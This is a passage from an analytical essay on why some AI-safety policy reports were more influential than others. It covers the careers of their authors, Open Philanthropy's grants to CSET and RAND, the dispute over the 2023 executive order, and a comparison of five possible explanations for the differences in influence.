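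Arnold and Toner's model for learning from accidents was aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can legally demand evidence. No body in AI has comparable powers. In 2026 METR urged companies to log incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. METR's own investigation at OpenAI lasted six days, and OpenAI could remove material from the published report, according to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

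## Why some of these works had more influence than others

Governments acted on parts of most of these works, but usually after other people had called for the same measures. The authors' and sponsors' careers and funding are easier to trace than what happened to a recommendation.

### Five careers

Jason Matheny is linked to more of these cases than anyone else. He commissioned the Belfer study while at IARPA. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, and in January 2019 he founded CSET. He worked at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, holding three titles in technology and national security, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He moved to RAND in July 2022, according to his *Jason Matheny Biography*, and was still its president in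 April 2026 (RAND 2026).

After the Belfer study, Greg Allen went to CNAS, where he wrote about China's AI strategy. In September 2019, CNAS announced that he was leaving for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (CNAS 2019), where he became director of strategy and policy. In April 2022 he moved to another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS 2022). He announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* in April 2026 and now runs his own research firm. A speaker's biography from SEMICON Taiwan, a chip industry conference, quotes The Economist's description of two of his reports on export controls as "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". The first report explained the chip controls that the United States announced in October 2022, but it appeared a few days after the announcement,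 so it cannot have caused them.

Helen Toner worked as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's Oxford centre (CSET's *Helen Toner*). She joined CSET when it opened. In September 2021 she also joined OpenAI's board, which gave her more direct power over a leading AI company than any of the other authors has held. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman had already complained about a CSET paper, co-written by Toner, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board. She took over at CSET in September 2025, at first temporarily (CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*), and now leads a team of about 50.

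Andrew Lohn had moved from RAND to CSET by 2020 and later served on the staff of the National Security Council. Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 and later led its work on frontier safety and governance. In May 2024 he helped announce the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which describes dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards to add when a model approaches them. In his 2018 agenda he had imagined a laboratory close to a breakthrough that needed such advice.

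These jobs gave the authors a chance to act on their ideas. It is less clear how much the reports helped them get the jobs, because employers looking for someone who understood both AI and security had few candidates in 2019. Matheny already held a senior post when Allen and Chan began to write.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

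| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | £13.3 million |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million |

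The CSET grants come to about $102 million and the RAND gifts to $27 million. The Oxford money went to the whole institute, and Dafoe's centre there had only five full-time researchers in 2018. Dafoe reported that year that his centre also had other donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave $276,000. CSET also had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records $3 million in 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity.

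In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained at length its first grant to the center. It wrote that it shared the view of technological superiority in Danzig's *Technology Roulette* and wanted officials to have better advice about accidents and arms races involving AI. No other document ties one of these texts so clearly to a large decision. But Open Philanthropy had paid to publicise Danzig's report, so Danzig may have expressed what the donor already believed.

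Open Philanthropy also warned that useful advice might not be possible yet, and that drawing attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, but five months later Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million, so CSET could evidently raise money without its founder. According to a Georgetown article, the figure was $42 million and would fund CSET through 2025.

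Open Philanthropy's gifts were a small part of RAND's income, which is several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government clients. They were more useful than their size suggests because Matheny could decide how to spend them, whereas clients usually pay for research on their own questions. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he discussed how RAND balances its researchers' freedom against tight budgets and political demands.

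Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, reports in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* that the second gift paid for a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. The 2024 and May 2025 gifts went to similar work. The $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. That centre houses the initiative on the geopolitics of general AI that helped commission the 2025 papers by Kreps and colleagues. Donor money therefore supported RAND's return to a subject that Geist and Lohn had left out of their main analysis.

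### A "RAND Corporation for AI"

Allen and Chan wanted the Pentagon to pay for a "RAND Corporation for AI", and the original RAND was a good precedent. In 1946 the Army Air Forces gave Project RAND a $10 million contract, access to secrets and wide freedom over what to study. RAND's early work on deterrence was ready by the time presidents had to rely on it.

CSET opened eighteen months after the Belfer study. Its launch announcement, reprinted by Dataversity, called it the largest American centre for AI and policy. Like early RAND, it mixed disciplines, with a founding team that included a data scientist from IARPA, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and an analyst who had followed Chinese science for the CIA. One of its stated goals was to prepare people for government jobs, and several of its researchers soon moved into such jobs.

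The Pentagon did not found CSET, and this affected its work as well as its budget. CSET could choose its own subjects and publish nearly everything, but it started without the access to war plans that RAND had as a contractor. Its work on accidents also stayed close to existing technology, while RAND's early strategists had spent years studying hypothetical wars. Since 2025, RAND's research on general AI has come closer to the long-range analysis that Allen and Chan wanted.

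The proposal was about half fulfilled, with a private donor taking the Pentagon's place. It is unclear how much credit the Belfer study deserves, because Matheny, who commissioned it, also founded CSET and may have had the idea before Allen and Chan wrote it down.

### The 2023 executive order and the dispute over donors

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* shows that it covered subjects from privacy and discrimination to jobs and the government's own use of AI. Section 4, on safety, required companies to tell the government when they trained a very powerful model, how the model did in safety tests, and how they protected its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic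 operations.

In December Politico reported that RAND researchers had played a key part in these requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. Politico also described Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the White House before joining RAND. Matheny sat on a trust that could choose some of Anthropic's directors, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* followed with a list of such connections.

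The critics had two main complaints. One was that donors who feared human extinction were drawing officials' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. The other was that a few rich people could shape the law by paying for the experts officials consulted.

RAND's spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions of the order. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre funded partly by Open Philanthropy, complained to VentureBeat of a "conspiratorial tone" and said that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order, and that companies had promised the White House months before his team's report on protecting model weights that they would protect theirs. He added that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone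 with long experience in the field had probably met some.

Open Philanthropy publicly justified the RAND gifts by saying that policymakers needed better information to make wise decisions. Its earlier worry about premature regulation is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had always wanted a crackdown. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by then.

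Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the most hostile version of the charge in a 2024 letter to Matheny. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had given Congress six weeks before Biden signed it. He also cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts.

The match with the testimony is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because officials must have been far along with the order by then. The drafts are much better evidence. If Politico was right about them, RAND influenced this order more directly than any of the five works influenced any policy. RAND did not deny helping, so the dispute is about how much it helped and whose interests it served.

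Cruz's case was weaker on the second point. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it was not, and he described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust nine months after Matheny had left it. He also argued that the order protected established companies, but its reporting threshold was so high that no released model was publicly known to exceed it, and the first companies to reach it would be the largest developers, including Anthropic.

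A milder criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a donor can have influence by choosing which experts to fund, without instructing them. Officials then hear more often from people who share the donor's priorities, perhaps sincerely.

The Washington Examiner's documents illustrate this. While at the White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the October 2022 chip controls. He told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. He also said that Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

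CSET had spent years mapping the supply chain for advanced chips, and this work probably did more to change American policy than anything the centre wrote about accidents. Anthropic later supported the export controls on these chips, but many officials with no connection to the company also wanted to slow China's progress.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Department of Commerce had drafted detailed reporting rules but never finished them. Trump signed his own order in June 2026, after calling off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes new cybersecurity requirements and a voluntary framework for deploying the most advanced models securely.

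The preamble of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises the previous administration for constraining developers. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order also disclaims any power to require them to get a licence before releasing a model. The administration shares some of the earlier concern about powerful models but has rejected the kind of compulsory reporting rules that RAND helped to write.

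In 2026 the people in this network have less access to the White House than they had under Biden, and Cruz has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025. Their institutions have fared better. In January 2026 RAND promoted Jim Mitre from head of its division for global and emerging risks to chief research officer (RAND (2026)). Toner leads CSET, and Dafoe's move to DeepMind gave him more direct access to decisions about advanced AI than most officials have.

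### Five explanations compared

Of the five possible causes of influence, only the demand that followed ChatGPT arrived after all of these works had come out. Each work either had or lacked the other four when it was published.

| Work | Sponsor inside government | Familiar framing | Steps an agency could take | Open Philanthropy money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer study | Yes | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes | None known |
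| RAND's 2018 paper | No | Yes, nuclear stability | Few | None known |
| Oxford agenda | No | No | Hardly any | Yes |
| CNAS reports | No, but both authors had worked at the Pentagon | Yes, accidents | Yes | For Danzig's report |
| CSET's accident work | No | Yes, accidents | Yes | Yes |

Some works may have had more influence because they had **a sponsor inside government**. The Belfer study is the best example, since it had an interested reader in office from the start, but the Pentagon did not create the strong safety offices the study recommended. The 2017 Hague study also had a defence ministry behind it and had little visible influence, while CSET had more without a government client. An ally who takes office later may be more useful than a sponsor at the beginning. Michael Horowitz took ideas he had developed with Scharre into the Pentagon, and Buchanan took CSET's knowledge of chips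 into the White House.

Familiar language seems to win readers more reliably than it changes policy. Nuclear specialists could use Geist and Lohn's paper without accepting anything about superintelligence. Danzig wrote about accidents, which officers already understood, but his proposal to help America's opponents still made very little progress. The Oxford agenda was not framed in such familiar terms, and officials mostly ignored it, although it helped to found a field.

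One possible explanation is that the more influential works made recommendations an agency could act on. CSET's accident work gives this only limited support, because Congress and the regulators had already started on several of the measures. The Belfer study is a better test because its 11 recommendations had the same authors, sponsor and framing. The government paid for research on fail-safe systems but did not create an AI safety office with powers like Admiral Rickover's. The Pentagon could have done either, but research adds to somebody's budget, while a strong safety office takes decisions away from people who would rather keep them. A practical recommendation therefore also has to take little power away from officials, and some of the most valuable safety measures don't meet that condition.

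Donor funding explains well which institutions could hire and keep people, but it explains less about the influence of individual texts. The Belfer study and RAND's 2018 paper were widely read without it. The Future of Humanity Institute closed after its dispute with the university, despite having £13.3 million in funding.

RAND comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it avoided the subject of superintelligence in 2018 and had a centre for general AI by 2025. But Matheny arrived in July 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and the first donation followed in April 2023. These three likely causes fell within nine months, so nobody can tell how much the money contributed.

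**The demand created by ChatGPT** explains much of the timing. The executive order, the AI safety institutes and most of RAND's work on general AI came after ChatGPT's release. But the government announced the chip controls nearly eight weeks before the release, and Congress ordered a framework for AI risk in January 2021, so this demand can't explain either of those. It also can't explain by itself why one work did better than another, since all five benefited from the same surge of interest.

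Donor funding and the release of ChatGPT together explain more of the difference in influence than either does alone. Donors paid people to study the subject when few officials were asking about it, so those people were available when officials began asking after November 2022. This explanation fits CSET, RAND and the Oxford group. It fits the Belfer study less well, because Allen was working at the Pentagon by 2019 with no reported grant from Open Philanthropy.

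### Whether silence about superintelligence helped

Dafoe engaged most with superintelligence, Allen and Chan and the RAND authors somewhat less, and Scharre, Arnold and Toner hardly at all. Official use of their work follows roughly the reverse order. A plausible reason is that in 2018 an officer could circulate a paper on missile launchers or friendly fire without the ridicule that a paper on superintelligence might have brought.

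However, the works that avoided the subject also addressed officials rather than researchers and made smaller requests. A government can pay for a testbed in one budget, but an agreement with China on superintelligence would take years even if every official believed in the danger. The Oxford agenda might have had just as little effect on legislation if Dafoe had kept his list of research questions but removed every mention of superintelligence.

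Many reports on military AI from the same years also avoided discussing superintelligence, and most of them are forgotten. A fair test of whether avoiding the subject made a work more influential would have to include those reports, along with forgotten works that did discuss it.

Five works are too few to test five explanations. Each explanation can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and five works can show at most five of them. The works are also too closely linked to count as independent cases. Matheny, Danzig and Toner each connect at least two of them, and Allen, Scharre and Dafoe all worked on the Malicious Use report. Remco Zwetsloot compiled a syllabus on AI and security for the Oxford centre and then went to Georgetown.

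If Matheny's promotion or Moskovitz's fortune lifted the whole group, all five works would have gained, whatever they contained about superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that people in the group thought about how much to say in public. In 2019 Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to "communicate carefully" to avoid prompting early regulation. The same caution may have kept speculative subjects such as superintelligence out of CSET's briefs, though the remark itself was about regulation.

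Such caution may also have created distrust. When reporters began to trace the connections in 2023, readers who knew CSET or RAND only through their sober reports could easily suspect that the authors had been hiding their real concerns. Critics had less to uncover about an author who had discussed extinction openly from the start, as Dafoe did.

By 2025, discussing general AI had become much less professionally risky. Mitre testified about it to a Senate subcommittee that year, and RAND promoted him the following year. We can't tell from his experience how the Pentagon would have treated the same testimony in 2018.
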